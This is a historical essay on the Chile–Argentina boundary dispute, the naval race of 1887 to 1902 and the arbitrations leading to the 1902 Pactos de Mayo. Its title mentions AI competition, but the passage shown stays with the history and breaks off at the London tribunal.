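# The 1902 Pactos de Mayo: how Chile and Argentina ended their naval race, and what the case says about AI competition

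## The two countries, the border and the terms needed

The Pactos de Mayo (May Pacts) are four agreements that Chile and Argentina signed in Santiago on 28 May 1902. Over the previous decade, each country had bought warships to match the other, and they had come close to war more than once, though they have never fought one. The pacts were a preliminary act on foreign policy, a general treaty of arbitration (in which an outside party makes a binding decision on a dispute), a convention limiting the two navies, and an act asking the British arbitrator to mark the disputed border on the ground. The naval limits lasted only a few years, but Chile was still invoking the arbitration treaty in 1964, in the dispute covered by the United Nations' *Argentine-Chile Frontier Case* (1966).

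### Chile and Argentina after the War of the Pacific

Chile came out of the War of the Pacific (1879–83) as the leading military power on the west coast of South America. It had fought Peru and Bolivia together, largely over the mineral wealth of the Atacama desert. By January 1881 its army held Lima and the Peruvian fleet no longer existed. In *Chile y Argentina al borde de la guerra (1881-1902)*, the historian Pablo Lacoste describes alarm in the neighbouring capitals, where many officials thought Chile had broken the regional balance of power and some observers compared it to Prussia.

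The conquered provinces of Tarapacá and Antofagasta also made Chile money. They held deposits of nitrate, a mineral salt used in fertiliser and gunpowder, which Chile sold all over the world. According to *Nuestro deber en la hora actual* (Manzano-Iturra, 2024), the Chilean treasury spent the proceeds on railways, schools and public works, and also on defence, including costly dry docks at the port of Talcahuano.

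Argentina's economy depended on the pampas, the grasslands behind Buenos Aires. The country sold wool, hides and meat to Europe and, from the 1880s, growing amounts of wheat and maize. Its population had been roughly equal to Chile's around 1870, but immigrants were arriving in large numbers, and the censuses of 1895 counted about 4 million people in Argentina and 2.7 million in Chile. In the 1880s Chile had the better navy and the stronger military reputation, while Argentina was growing faster. Export income made it easy for both countries to borrow in Europe, as Lacoste points out, so either government could order warships out of proportion to its country's size.

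Their quarrel over territory was older than the war. Both had inherited their claims from the Spanish empire, which had never drawn a clear line through the far south. In 1843 Chile founded a fort on the Strait of Magellan, the sheltered passage between the Atlantic and the Pacific, and in 1847 the Argentine government objected. Scholars on each side then published colonial documents to prove their country's title. The dispute spread from the strait to the whole of Patagonia, where indigenous peoples lived and neither state had much control until Argentina's military campaigns of the late 1870s. Lacoste puts the area in dispute in 1879 at 1.5 million square kilometres; other estimates are closer to one million.

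### The border rule of 1881

Chile and Argentina divided this territory in a treaty signed in Buenos Aires on 23 July 1881, while Chilean troops were still in Lima. The American ministers in the two capitals, both named Osborn, had drafted a proposal that restarted the talks. Argentina received Patagonia east of the Andes. Chile kept the shores of the strait, apart from a strip at the Atlantic entrance, on condition that the strait stayed permanently neutral and unfortified. The two governments split Tierra del Fuego, the large island to the south, along a meridian. They also agreed to submit any later dispute to a friendly power.

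The negotiators chose the Andes for the long border north of the 52nd parallel. In the English text in the United Nations' *The Cordillera of the Andes Boundary Case (Argentina, Chile)* (1902), the line runs along "the most elevated crests of said Cordilleras that may divide the waters". A point on the border therefore has to lie both on the highest crests and on the water divide, the line separating rain that drains to the Atlantic from rain that drains to the Pacific.

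Where the Andes form a single ridge, the tests give the same line, because rain runs down whichever side it falls on and the top of the ridge is the divide. The two lines coincided from the San Francisco Pass, near 27° south, to the Pérez Rosales Pass, near 41° south, except at Lake Lácar. Farther south, the peaks are more numerous and more scattered, and rivers that rise east of them cut through the range to reach the Pacific. The divide there is often well east of the high summits, on comparatively low ground near the Argentine plains.

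The valley of the Palena, between 43° and 44° south, is an example. The river's upper course, which Argentines call the Carrenleufú or Corcovado, crosses the open Patagonian plateau. The river then turns west through a gap in the Andes and reaches the Pacific on the Chilean side. Of the area's three mountain chains, the westernmost is the highest and has snow all year. A border on the highest peaks would follow that chain and cross the river where it breaks through, leaving the upper and middle valley to Argentina. A border on the water divide would instead go around the river's sources, east of all three chains, leaving the whole valley to Chile. Going by the distances in the United Nations text, the two lines are at least 50 kilometres apart.

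Each line satisfies only part of the phrase. The western line follows the highest crests, but the river cuts through them, so they do not divide the waters. The eastern line does divide the waters, but along lower crests. Argentina held that the border followed the peaks, which moved it towards the Pacific, while Chile held that it followed the divide, which moved it towards the Atlantic.

The British tribunal concluded in 1902 that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule did not fit the geography. It also noted that the two readings differed in practice, because surveyors can trace a water divide on the ground once they know the river basins, while a line of "highest peaks" stays vague until somebody lists the peaks.

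Ignorance of the ground seems to explain most of this. The south was barely explored in 1881, and the tribunal thought the easy fit further north had probably led the negotiators to expect the same everywhere. Francisco Moreno, the explorer who later became Argentina's boundary expert, had already complained in 1879 that the two countries were arguing about southern lands they did not know and a mountain divide whose course nobody had established.

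Even the translations differed in ways that favored one side or the other. The Spanish text places the line between the *vertientes* that descend on either side, a word that can mean slopes or springs. A translation published in Buenos Aires in 1898 uses "slopes". The version that Chile (1902) put before the tribunal refers to the sources of streams, which suits a border based on rivers.

### The protocol of 1893 and the agreement of 1896

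The treaty required each government to appoint an expert, and the two experts were to mark the line together. A convention of 1888 gave them assistants and a procedure. The experts soon disagreed, and on 1 May 1893 the governments signed a protocol to clarify the rule.

The 1893 protocol did little to clarify the border. The negotiators repeated the 1881 treaty's phrase about dividing the waters and called it the experts' invariable rule, which pleased Chile. But they also assigned Argentina all lands and waters east of the line, including "parts of rivers", and Chile everything to the west. A true water divide never cuts a river into parts, so Argentina could find support for its own reading in the same clause. The protocol's main achievement was to bar each country from claiming coast on the other's ocean. Near the 52nd parallel the Andes run down among the inlets of the Pacific, and a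 border that strictly followed the peaks might have given Argentina a harbour there, so the protocol reserved those coasts for Chile.

By 1896 three disputes were open. The American envoy in Santiago, Strobel, in *Mr. Strobel to Mr. Olney*, set them out in a dispatch to Washington that May:

- the Puna de Atacama, a high desert plateau in the north that Chile occupied and Argentina claimed through Bolivia;
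- a boundary marker at the San Francisco Pass, which the Argentines said the surveyors had put in the wrong place;
- the choice between peaks and divide along the whole border further south.

Strobel thought the earlier texts gave "reasonable arguments for either contention", the same view that the British tribunal reached six years later.

The agreement he enclosed, signed on 17 April 1896, dealt with each dispute separately. Chile gave way on the marker. Argentina refused to submit the Puna to arbitration, so the two governments agreed to trace the line there with Bolivia's help. For the remaining border, some 2,900 kilometres long, they named the British government as arbitrator. If the experts disagreed and the governments could not settle the matter, a British commission would study the ground, and Britain would then decide by applying the treaty and the protocol. Either government could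 call in the arbitrator on its own sixty days after a disagreement came to light, so neither could block a decision by refusing to join the request. Work on the undisputed stretches was to continue in the meantime.

Strobel hoped this would end the controversy, but the governments did not formally submit their case until November 1898, in a year of acute crisis. According to the international lawyer Akande's summary of the pleadings, Argentina argued for an "orographical" frontier, based on mountains, and Chile for a "hydrographical" one, based on water.

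In all these agreements, arbitration means that a third party accepted in advance by both sides makes a binding decision on a dispute. A third party that offers good offices brings the two governments together and may suggest terms, but has no power to decide. The two Osborns offered good offices in 1881. Britain later arbitrated the border between Chile and Argentina but lent only its good offices to the naval agreement. Accounts of 1902 often treat the two roles as one.

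### Peru, Bolivia and the value of Argentine neutrality

Chile had won its northern war without securing a complete peace. In the Treaty of Ancón of October 1883, Peru gave up Tarapacá permanently. Chile was to hold the provinces of Tacna and Arica, just to the north, for ten years, after which the inhabitants would vote on which country to belong to. The country that won the vote would pay the other ten million pesos. The ten years ended in 1894, but Chile and Peru could not agree on the terms of the vote and did not hold it. The question stayed open for decades, and the United Nations list of arbitral awards includes a decision on it dated 4 March 1925.

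Chile and Bolivia had only a truce, signed in 1884, which left Chile in control of Bolivia's former coast and Bolivia without a port. In 1889 Bolivia signed the Puna de Atacama over to Argentina, and in return Argentina dropped its claim to the district of Tarija. Chilean troops were in the Puna at the time. Manzano-Iturra reads the exchange as a deliberate and very risky Bolivian attempt to turn Chile's quarrel with Bolivia into a quarrel with Argentina. Whatever the motive, the exchange had roughly that effect. It also upset Chile's talks with Bolivia about a final peace when it became known in the mid-1890s.

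Both northern neighbours thus had reasons to want the results of the war reopened, and Chile had to consider what Argentina would do if they tried. Peru had tried before to draw Argentina in, after making a secret alliance with Bolivia in 1873. Lacoste cites instructions of March 1879 in which the Peruvian foreign ministry told its envoy in Buenos Aires to ask Argentina to join the alliance or, failing that, to let Peru use the Argentine flag to buy one or two armoured ships in Europe. A day later the ministry authorised him to offer Argentina a stretch of Pacific coast. This evidence comes from archives that Chilean troops captured near Lima, as reported by a Chilean historian, and Lacoste adds that Peruvian historians flatly reject the story of a plot to crush Chile.

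Argentina stayed neutral in that war, despite large demonstrations in Buenos Aires supporting Peru and Bolivia. More than a hundred Argentine officers volunteered to fight for Peru. One of them, the future president Roque Sáenz Peña, signed the surrender of Arica as the senior surviving officer.

Argentina gave Chile more cause for concern in January 1892, when the United States came close to war with Chile over the killing of sailors from the American cruiser *Baltimore* in Valparaíso. The Argentine foreign minister, Estanislao Zeballos, told the American minister that Argentina could send food from Salta to an invading force at Antofagasta and let American troops cross its territory. The American minister reported the conversation to Washington in a confidential dispatch.

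This does not make an Argentine attack likely. Zeballos led one faction, and the rival group around the former presidents Bartolomé Mitre and Julio Roca had kept the country out of the war of 1879 to attract settlers and British capital. But Chile could not count on that group always winning. An Argentine promise of neutrality in the Pacific was valuable to Chile, and Argentina could make one without giving up territory or ships.

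### Arms and ships

A security dilemma arises when the arms one state buys for its own safety make its rival less safe and prompt the rival to respond, even if neither intends to attack. Chile could use its docks at Talcahuano just to maintain the ships it already had, but its neighbours followed the work closely and could not tell from the docks alone what Chile meant to do with the fleet.

Three types of warship matter most in this case: battleships, protected cruisers and armoured cruisers. A battleship was the largest and most heavily protected warship of its day, with thick armour and the biggest guns, and was built to fight other battleships. Cruisers were lighter and usually faster, and were suited to patrol, scouting and escort. A protected cruiser had an armoured deck that lay flat across the hull and sloped down below the waterline at the sides. This deck covered the engines and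 ammunition, but the sides of the ship had no armour. An armoured cruiser also had a belt of armour along its sides, so it could withstand much heavier fire. Argentina gained its lead in armoured cruisers, partly because the best of them were similar enough to small battleships to fight in the line of battle.

Navies compared ships by displacement, the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. The British rated cruisers above 5,000 tons as first class, those between 3,000 and 5,000 as second class, and smaller ones as third class.

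### Main events, 1881–1908

- **January 1881:** Chilean troops occupy Lima.
- **23 July 1881:** Chile and Argentina sign the boundary treaty.
- **October 1883:** Peru and Chile make peace, leaving Tacna and Arica for a later vote.
- **1884:** Bolivia and Chile agree on a truce.
- **20 August 1888:** Chile and Argentina agree how their experts will mark the border.
- **1889:** Bolivia signs the Puna de Atacama over to Argentina.
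- **1891:** Civil war in Chile.
- **January 1892:** Chile and the United States come close to war over the *Baltimore*.
- **1 May 1893:** Chile and Argentina sign the protocol explaining the border rule.
- **17 April 1896:** The two governments name Britain as arbitrator.
- **November 1898:** They formally submit the southern border to British arbitration.
- **February 1899:** The two presidents meet at the Strait of Magellan.
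- **24 March 1899:** An award divides the Puna de Atacama.
- **January 1901:** Queen Victoria dies, and Edward VII succeeds her as arbitrator.
- **28 May 1902:** Chile and Argentina sign the Pactos de Mayo.
- **20 November 1902:** Edward VII gives his award on the southern border.
- **9 January 1903:** The two governments agree how to carry out the naval convention.
- **October 1904:** Chile and Bolivia sign a final peace treaty.
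- **1907:** The five-year term of the naval convention ends.
- **December 1908:** Argentina's Congress approves a new naval programme in answer to Brazil's dreadnoughts, battleships of a new and more powerful type.

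## How the naval race worked, 1887–1902

Between 1887 and early 1902, Chile ordered or bought ten cruisers and battleships, and Argentina eleven. The table lists them in order and leaves out destroyers and torpedo boats, the small, fast craft that attacked larger ships with torpedoes. Most of the displacements and prices come from historian Luis Cáceres's chapter in Garay Vera and Tapia Figueroa (2021), *Las relaciones internacionales regionales de Chile hacia 1904*. Dashes stand for missing prices.

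| Date of order | Buyer | Ship | Type | Tons | Built in | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | Chile | *Capitán Prat* | Battleship | 6,900 | France | Part of £3,129,500 |
| 1887 | Chile | *Presidente Errázuriz*, *Presidente Pinto* | Protected cruisers | 2,100 each | France | Part of £3,129,500 |
| 1888 | Argentina | *Libertad*, *Independencia* | Small battleships for river and coast | 2,300 each | Britain | – |
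| 1890 | Argentina | *Veinticinco de Mayo* | Protected cruiser | 3,500 | Britain | – |
| 1891 | Argentina | *Nueve de Julio* | Protected cruiser | 3,500 | Britain | – |
| Late 1892 | Chile | *Blanco Encalada* | Protected cruiser | 5,000 | Britain (Armstrong) | – |
| 1893–94 | Argentina | *Buenos Aires* | Protected cruiser | 4,800 | Britain (Armstrong) | £383,000 |
| May 1895 | Chile | *Esmeralda* | Armoured cruiser | 7,000 | Britain | £554,000 |
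| July 1895 | Argentina | *Garibaldi* | Armoured cruiser | 6,800 | Italy (Ansaldo) | – |
| August 1895 | Chile | *Ministro Zenteno* | Protected cruiser | 3,450 | Britain | £265,000 |
| December 1895 or April 1896 | Chile | *O'Higgins* | Armoured cruiser | 8,500 | Britain | £619,000 |
| 25 April 1896 | Argentina | *San Martín* | Armoured cruiser | 6,900 | Italy | – |
| 1897–98 | Argentina | *Pueyrredón*, *General Belgrano* | Armoured cruisers | 6,900 each | Italy | – |
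| Late 1901 | Chile | *Chacabuco* | Protected cruiser | 4,500 | Britain (Armstrong) | – |
| 23 December 1901 | Argentina | *Rivadavia*, *Moreno* | Armoured cruisers | 8,000 each | Italy (Ansaldo) | – |
| Late 1901 or early 1902 | Chile | *Constitución*, *Libertad* | Battleships | 12,000 each | Britain | Part of £3,000,000 |
| 1901–02 | Argentina | Two battleships, perhaps never ordered | Battleships | 15,000–16,000 each | Italy (Ansaldo) | – |

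Chile appropriated £3,129,500 for its whole programme of 1887, and in January 1902 its Congress allowed the government to spend up to £3,000,000 on arms of all kinds. The four ships priced individually cost between £73 and £80 a ton, so a government could estimate fairly well what it would pay to match a rival's purchase.

The last row is the least certain. By one account, Argentina sent the Ansaldo yard an inquiry, and possibly a full order, for a 15,000-ton design in May 1901. Garay (2012), in *Las carreras armamentistas navales entre Argentina, Chile y Brasil (1891-1923)*, treats the two ships as firm orders, while Heinsfeld (2019), in *Argentina x Chile*, says Argentina dropped them at the planning stage. The best evidence is a cable of 22 March 1902, in Bóveda, *Las maniobras navales de 1902*, in which the Argentine banker Ernesto Tornquist told his London contacts that the government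 was still negotiating for two armoured ships. Tornquist was close to President Julio Roca and wanted London to take the race seriously, so he had little reason to understate how far the purchase had gone.

Argentina was ahead on paper in 1902 only if these two planned battleships are counted. Heinsfeld's table, which includes ships under construction, gives Argentina 86,390 tons and Chile 66,440. Without the battleships' 32,000 tons, Argentina's total falls to 54,390.

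### A market in ready-built warships

Neither country built large warships. Garay points out that neither developed a naval industry during the race, although Chile built an advanced railway industry. Both relied on European yards, mainly Armstrong in England and Ansaldo in Genoa. Armstrong sold cruisers to both navies, and one of its subsidiaries supplied the guns for Argentina's Italian ships.

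A new ship took two years or more to arrive after it was ordered. Chile ordered the *O'Higgins* in April 1896 at the latest and received it in July 1898. A government in a hurry could buy a ship already under construction, because some yards began hulls before they had a customer and some governments gave up ships they had ordered. Argentina bought the *Veinticinco de Mayo* this way in 1890. The *Ministro Zenteno* was originally a Brazilian order. The *Garibaldi* was meant for Italy's navy until the Italian government agreed to let Argentina have it. Bóveda credits Roca, then out of office, with arranging the sale, and says that Argentina kept the Italian name out of gratitude. Armstrong had launched the *Chacabuco* in 1897 and still had it for sale when Chile wanted a cruiser in 1901.

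These purchases could change the balance within months. In May 1898 the Chilean government learned that Argentina meant to buy two more cruisers of the *Garibaldi* type, and both reached the River Plate before the end of the year. On 5 August Chile's envoy in Buenos Aires, Joaquín Walker Martínez, wrote home that Chile was certain to win a war if it fought then. He warned that in three months the odds at sea would be against Chile and the snow blocking the mountain passes would have melted. Brazil's minister in Buenos Aires also warned, in a report that Heinsfeld quotes, that Chile might turn to force before the Argentine navy grew. Chile had a reason to fight before it lost its lead, even if it would have preferred not to fight at all. The two governments agreed on arbitration that September.

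In Cáceres's yearly totals, Argentina had more tonnage in 1892 and Chile in 1893, and the lead then changed hands every year until 1898. Chile's lead in 1893 was only 355 tons out of about 20,000, but it led by 8,600 tons in 1897, and Argentina led by 9,000 a year later. The result also depends on which vessels a historian counts. Heinsfeld's figures for 1898 put Chile ahead instead, by 46,082 tons to 43,078.

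Buyers could not always get the ships they wanted. In 1901 Chile offered the United States well over the normal price for two ships of its *Indiana* class, but Washington refused because it did not want to take sides. Rumours of sales also outpaced actual sales. In 1896 the Brazilian minister in Santiago reported that Chile had just acquired a powerful armoured ship built in England for Japan, but no ship in the table fits that description.

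Crews were harder to find than ships. The *Garibaldi* arrived in Argentina on 31 December 1896 with 573 men, more than 300 of them foreigners. Commodore Martín Rivadavia, who led the Argentine naval commission in Europe, complained to Roca that he could not hire torpedo specialists from the Austrian navy because Chile was paying them more. Chile was also recruiting British reserve officers as navigators. Argentina introduced naval conscription in September 1900, but its navy minister told Congress in May 1902 that in peacetime he could keep at most half the necessary men in service. Bóveda writes that Argentina's inexperienced, multinational crews were no guarantee that its ships would perform well in a war.

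### Who was reacting to whom?

Most accounts describe each country as responding to the other with a slightly better ship, much like in a security dilemma. Some people saw it this way at the time. A Chilean newspaper that Heinsfeld quotes wrote that Argentines thought Chile was arming only to attack them, and that Chileans thought the same of Argentina.

The cruiser that Chile ordered in 1892 fits this account well. That April, the government considered its navy large enough and turned down a cruiser that Armstrong had offered on good terms. A few months later, after news of Argentina's growing fleet, it ordered a cruiser from the same yard. The new ship also replaced the old *Blanco Encalada*, which Chile had lost in the civil war of 1891. But Chile had already lost that ship when it refused Armstrong's offer, so the Argentine purchases better explain why it changed its mind.

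It is harder to tell which country was responding to the other in the orders of 1895. Chile bought fourteen vessels, large and small, for £1,876,000. Cáceres presents the whole programme as a response to Argentina's *Buenos Aires* and *Garibaldi*, but Chile ordered the *Esmeralda* in May, before Argentina signed for the *Garibaldi* on 14 July. Chile may have been responding to Argentina's plans, because its envoy in Buenos Aires had reported in October 1893 that Argentina was considering a large armoured ship.

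The hardest orders to interpret are those for Chile's *O'Higgins* and Argentina's *San Martín*, both of which the naval historian Robert Scheina dates to April 1896. He thinks the gap is too short to show which country was responding to the other, and that the orders may have been unrelated. Jonathan Grant, a historian of the arms trade, suggests that Argentina may have moved first to secure a definite lead, even a brief one. Cáceres dates the Chilean order to December 1895, which would put Chile first by about four months. Bóveda dates the *San Martín* contract to 25 April 1896, eight days after the two governments had named Britain as arbitrator. Scheina's caution seems right unless an exact date for the *O'Higgins* contract turns up. A contract date is in any case a poor guide to when a decision was made, and Cáceres says that lack of money kept Argentina from completing the *San Martín*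 purchase until early 1898.

After Roca and the Chilean president met in February 1899, neither country ordered a warship for more than two years. Historians disagree about who began the last round. Bóveda says Chile ordered its two battleships first and Argentina replied with the *Rivadavia* and *Moreno*, while Cáceres says Argentina ordered first. The dates favour Cáceres, since Argentina signed its contract on 23 December 1901 and Chile's Congress did not vote the money for the battleships until January 1902. But Chile had provoked Argentina. Its cabinet had decided on 30 November to buy six more cruisers at any price, as quickly as possible, and it bought the *Chacabuco* at about the same time. Roca had also told a Chilean envoy that Argentina would answer any Chilean purchase with twice as many ships. He presumably hoped to discourage Chile from buying, but the threat also meant that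 Chile's admirals could expect two new Argentine ships if they added even one cruiser.

Historians from each country tend to blame the other country for starting the race. Cáceres, who works mainly from Chilean archives, argues that Argentina drove it and that Chile armed to deter an attack and to bring Argentina to arbitration. He does not count the Chilean programme of 1887 as a first move, because President José Manuel Balmaceda justified it by Chile's position in the Pacific and did not mention Argentina. Two Argentine military historians cited by Garay say that Chile restarted the race in 1901 by buying six destroyers. Balmaceda's purpose does not settle who started the race, because Argentina could see the *Capitán Prat*, a ship three times the size of either of the battleships Argentina ordered the following year, but could not be sure how a later Chilean president would use it.

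### Prestige, Brazil and money

Garay argues that Argentina, Chile and Brazil all bought warships to rise in the international order, and that Argentina used its navy first to contain Chile and later Brazil. He thinks historians have been wrong to study the race as a quarrel between two countries. In his view, the other governments learned the value of controlling the sea from the War of the Pacific. Until then, even Brazil and Argentina had built their navies mainly to operate on rivers.

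Some evidence supports the part about prestige. Balmaceda spoke of keeping the "post of honour" that Chile had won in the Pacific, and by the end of the century historians were ranking the two fleets among the ten strongest in the world, far above what their populations would suggest. But prestige is hard to test, because a government seeking status would have bought much the same ships as one that was afraid. It also does little to explain timing. Pride could explain why Chile wanted a large navy in 1892, but hardly why it refused a cruiser in April and ordered one before the end of the year.

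Brazil mattered in this period mainly as a possible ally of Chile. Buenos Aires newspapers suspected that a trade and shipping agreement between Brazil and Chile concealed a secret pact, and one wrote that Chile would never fight Argentina without Brazilian help. No purchase in the table was clearly a response to a Brazilian one. Brazil's Congress approved a large naval programme in 1904, two years after the pacts, so the next race was more of a three-way rivalry than this one.

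Domestic politics and money also shaped the orders. The Chilean navy had fought on the winning side in the civil war of 1891, and an admiral, Jorge Montt, then became president, which helped the navy obtain funds. In Argentina, Rivadavia lamented in December 1896 that the government had no plan to buy more ships and no money to do so. Export income and European loans soon supplied the money, and Argentina bought the *Pueyrredón* and *General Belgrano*. The Argentine general staff admitted in 1897 that it had never had a building programme and bought ships as the moment required. Without a plan, the navy had little besides Chile's purchases to guide it, so its orders were more likely to be replies to Chile, but a good harvest or a new loan could also bring an order forward.

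### Argentina's plans for war at sea

No railway ran along the border, and the Andes were a formidable obstacle to a large army, so both governments expected to move and supply their troops by sea. According to Bóveda, the Argentine navy at first planned to defend the River Plate, the estuary on which Buenos Aires stands, and in 1890–91 it bought sixteen torpedo boats in England to prevent a blockade. Once it had armoured cruisers, it planned to fight the Chileans on the open sea.

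Manuel José García Mansilla, the officer Bóveda thinks would most likely have commanded the Argentine fleet in a war, wrote a study of operations against Chile. He wanted to fight a decisive battle in the South Atlantic off Santa Cruz, in Patagonia. If he lost, a reserve squadron would fight again farther north, and torpedo boats would deal with any Chilean ships that reached the River Plate. In 1896 the government also commissioned a British-owned company to build a railway from Bahía Blanca towards the Andes. The line had no commercial value but could carry troops across the desert. The dry dock at a new naval base near Bahía Blanca opened in March 1902.

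The navy rehearsed the defence of the capital early that year. It mobilised for sixty days in its largest exercise so far and called up its reserve for the first time. From 15 to 19 February, García Mansilla led the larger ships in a mock blockade of the River Plate, while Captain Valentín Feilberg defended the estuary with twenty-two torpedo boats and three destroyers. The torpedo boats attacked at night and had to come within 800 metres to fire. A boat counted as out of action if a ship kept it in its searchlight for sixty seconds. To avoid collisions, the torpedo boats had to keep their navigation lights burning under covers, but the wind kept blowing the covers off.

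On the night of the 17th, Lieutenant José Moneta brought the torpedo boat *Buchardo* up to García Mansilla's flagship, the *Patria*, and sounded his siren to show that he had fired. By Moneta's account, nobody on the *Patria* had put a light on him before then. García Mansilla congratulated him but would not accept that the ship was lost, arguing that the water was only eighteen feet deep and the torpedoes would have stuck in the seabed. The captain of the *Almirante Brown*, another of the blockading ships, recorded thirty-six attacks, five of them successful. García Mansilla left those five out of his official report and claimed in it that he had carried out his plan without difficulty.

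Bóveda suspects that politics influenced the verdict. A successful blockade would have meant that Buenos Aires was open to attack, and if the torpedo boats had won, the public might have asked why the country had spent so much on armoured cruisers. The defenders' reports have not survived, and Moneta's memoirs are hardly impartial. But the captain of the *Almirante Brown* was on García Mansilla's side in the exercise and had no obvious reason to invent successes for the other side.

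British manoeuvres in September 1902 supported the same conclusion. The committee that assessed them doubted that a fleet could still blockade a port defended by torpedo craft. If the committee was right, comparisons of total tonnage overstated the danger to each country's coast, because boats of 85 tons could threaten ships eighty times their size. The eleven smallest vessels in Chile's 1895 programme also cost only about £438,000 together, far less than the *O'Higgins* alone.

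### What the race did to Chile's army and navy

The race on land began with rifles. In 1892 Chile learned that Argentina was buying 100,000 Mauser rifles and 20,000 carbines, modern repeating weapons better than anything Argentina's neighbours had. The Argentine foreign minister, Zeballos, told the American minister that Argentina's contract with the German factory prevented it from supplying any other South American country. Chile nevertheless signed a contract in Berlin in December 1894 for 60,000 Mausers at 68 francs each, and by mid-1898 it had 122,000. Emil Körner, the German-born general who ran the Chilean general staff, insisted on the same calibre as the Argentine model. Cáceres infers that he wanted to be able to use captured ammunition.

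Körner's staff also prepared the army to fight in the mountains. Most of the guns Chile bought from 1894 to 1896 were mountain guns, which soldiers could take apart and load onto mules. By the end of 1898 the army had about 400 field and mountain guns, compared with 270 in Argentina. The staff drew up mobilisation plans in 1896 and 1897, and by August 1898 the army had trained more than 70,000 national guardsmen.

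The advantage did not last. Argentina ordered another 180 field and mountain guns in Germany, probably in the second half of 1898. In 1899 it bought 200 Maxim machine guns, while Chile had ordered 60 modern machine guns in 1896. Chile introduced compulsory military service in 1901, and Argentina did the same that December.

The Chilean navy grew faster than ever before, from 13,490 tons in 1892 to 47,804 in 1902, yet it lost its superiority over Argentina's. Its main ships had displaced about twice as much as Argentina's in 1885, but by 1902 its fleet was slightly smaller. Chile kept every ship mobilised from November 1901 to March 1902, though Bóveda writes that a shortage of money had reduced crew training and, even more, ship maintenance.

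## How outside arbitrators settled the border

### The crisis of August and September 1898

Chile and Argentina had agreed in 1896 that Britain would arbitrate their border dispute, but by the middle of 1898 it still had no case to decide. Either government could apply to Britain without the other, but only sixty days after the two countries' experts had formally recorded a disagreement. The experts, the historian Diego Barros Arana for Chile and Francisco Moreno for Argentina, had not yet produced complete boundary lines to compare. Delay suited Argentina better, because Chile expected to lose its naval lead before the end of the year.

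President Federico Errázuriz of Chile and his foreign minister, Admiral Juan José Latorre, gave the experts until 31 August to finish. *Solución arbitral patagónica chileno-argentina de 1902* (Jara Fernández and Mancilla González, 2017) reports that Barros Arana proposed a line from 26°52′45″ south, where the Puna de Atacama ends, to the 52nd parallel. Moreno missed a meeting on 27 August, perhaps because he was ill, and on 29 August objected that his colleague had left out the Puna. But by 3 September each expert had recorded a line for the border south of it. On 20 September Latorre and the Argentine minister in Santiago, Norberto Piñero, agreed to set the Puna aside and send the rest of the border to arbitration. They signed a record of the competing lines on 22 September.

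The news relieved people in both countries, who had been expecting war. But Jara Fernández and Mancilla González add that Argentines saw the arbitration largely as imposed by Chile, and the letters that reached London that November support this. On 23 November, sixty-two days after the September record, Chile's minister, Domingo Gana, wrote to ask Britain to take up the case (*Letter, the Chilean Minister in London to the Marquess of Salisbury*). Argentina's minister, Florencio Domínguez, wrote the same day because his government knew Chile was about to make the request. He said Argentina believed the sixty days had begun only on 11 October, when the papers from Santiago reached Buenos Aires, and that his government did not have its documents ready. The objection would have gained Argentina less than three weeks. Chile could go ahead alone, so Argentina had little reason to stay away, and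 Domínguez joined the request.

### The meeting in the Strait of Magellan

Julio Roca, who became president of Argentina that October, proposed that he and Errázuriz meet. According to *El abrazo del Estrecho*, by the retired Chilean vice-admiral Rodríguez Sepúlveda, Errázuriz accepted on condition that they not reopen the border question. They chose Punta Arenas, the Chilean port on the Strait of Magellan.

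Both men travelled in ships that their countries had bought for use against each other. Errázuriz came down the Pacific coast in the *O'Higgins*, with the *Ministro Zenteno* as escort, and anchored on 12 February 1899. Roca left Bahía Blanca in the *General Belgrano* and arrived on the 15th. He surprised his hosts by bringing his ships in from the west, through the channels of Tierra del Fuego. That afternoon he went aboard the *O'Higgins* and talked in private with Errázuriz and the two foreign ministers. There were banquets and toasts to friendship, and the *Belgrano* left on the 18th.

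Chileans and Argentines remember the meeting as the Embrace of the Strait. It did not settle any part of the border, which Errázuriz's condition had ruled out. The two governments had already agreed on a procedure for each disputed region, so the presidents did not need to discuss the subject.

### The Puna de Atacama

The 1881 rule was no help in the Puna, a plateau almost 4,000 metres high with neither a line of highest peaks nor a clear water divide, only low ridges running in several directions. Manzano-Iturra notes that the region was known for borax, a mineral used in industry, and that Chilean and Argentine officials were issuing competing permits there.

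In *Panamericanismo y arbitraje en conflictos de límites*, Zusman and Hevilla (2014) describe the procedure that Roca and Errázuriz approved in a secret agreement on 2 November 1898. Five delegates from each country would meet in Buenos Aires and try to draw the border. If they had not succeeded within ten days, a commission of three would draw it instead, and its decision would be final. The commission would consist of an Argentine, a Chilean and William Buchanan, the United States minister in Buenos Aires.

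The ten delegates met in March 1899 and failed to agree. They were senior politicians, among them the former Argentine president Bartolomé Mitre and Bernardo de Irigoyen, who had signed the treaty of 1881. José Evaristo Uriburu, Roca's predecessor as president, then represented Argentina on the commission, and Enrique Mac Iver, a former finance minister, represented Chile. Each could be expected to support his own government, which left the decision to Buchanan.

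Buchanan divided the line into seven sections and asked for a separate vote on each. He sided with Chile on the first and fourth and with Argentina on the second, third, fifth and sixth. All three men agreed on the seventh. Dividing the line probably made the result easier to accept, because Mac Iver had won two of the votes. But the sections were very unequal in value. Argentina received about 64,000 of the 75,000 square kilometres in dispute, or 85 per cent, and Chile received the remaining 11,000.

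Zusman and Hevilla emphasize Buchanan's straight lines, which they trace to the United States' practice of dividing western land into squares without regard to the terrain. Both delegations had wanted a border that followed the hills. The text of the award only partly supports Zusman and Hevilla's account. Most of the sections are straight lines, but they generally run from one summit to another, and the third follows a long series of named peaks and ridges south from the Socompa volcano. The last section ends at a point that the commission left for the British government to fix.

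The commission gave its decision on 24 March 1899, less than five months after the secret agreement. Chile lost most of a territory that its troops were holding, and it accepted the loss. In May 1904 the two governments allowed their surveyors to propose replacing a straight line with a nearby ridge if each side received fair compensation, because a natural feature might make a more permanent border. The surveyors kept to Buchanan's line.

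### The tribunal in London

The British arbitration took nearly four years. On 16 December 1898 the Foreign Office told the Chilean and Argentine ministers that Queen Victoria had agreed to let her government arbitrate. It then chose three men to examine the case and advise on the award. Lord Macnaghten, a judge of Britain's highest court, presided. The other two were Major-General Sir John Ardagh, the army's director of military intelligence, and Colonel Sir Thomas Holdich of the Royal Engineers, a geographer with long surveying experience.

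The arbitrators met only nine times, according to the minutes of the Tribunal of Arbitration (1902). At three sittings in May 1899, the secretary of the Chilean legation, Víctor Eastman, read out Barros Arana's nineteen-chapter statement defending the water divide. Domínguez's reply for Argentina was much shorter. He thought it was too early for long arguments and wanted the tribunal to collect geographical information and then study the ground.

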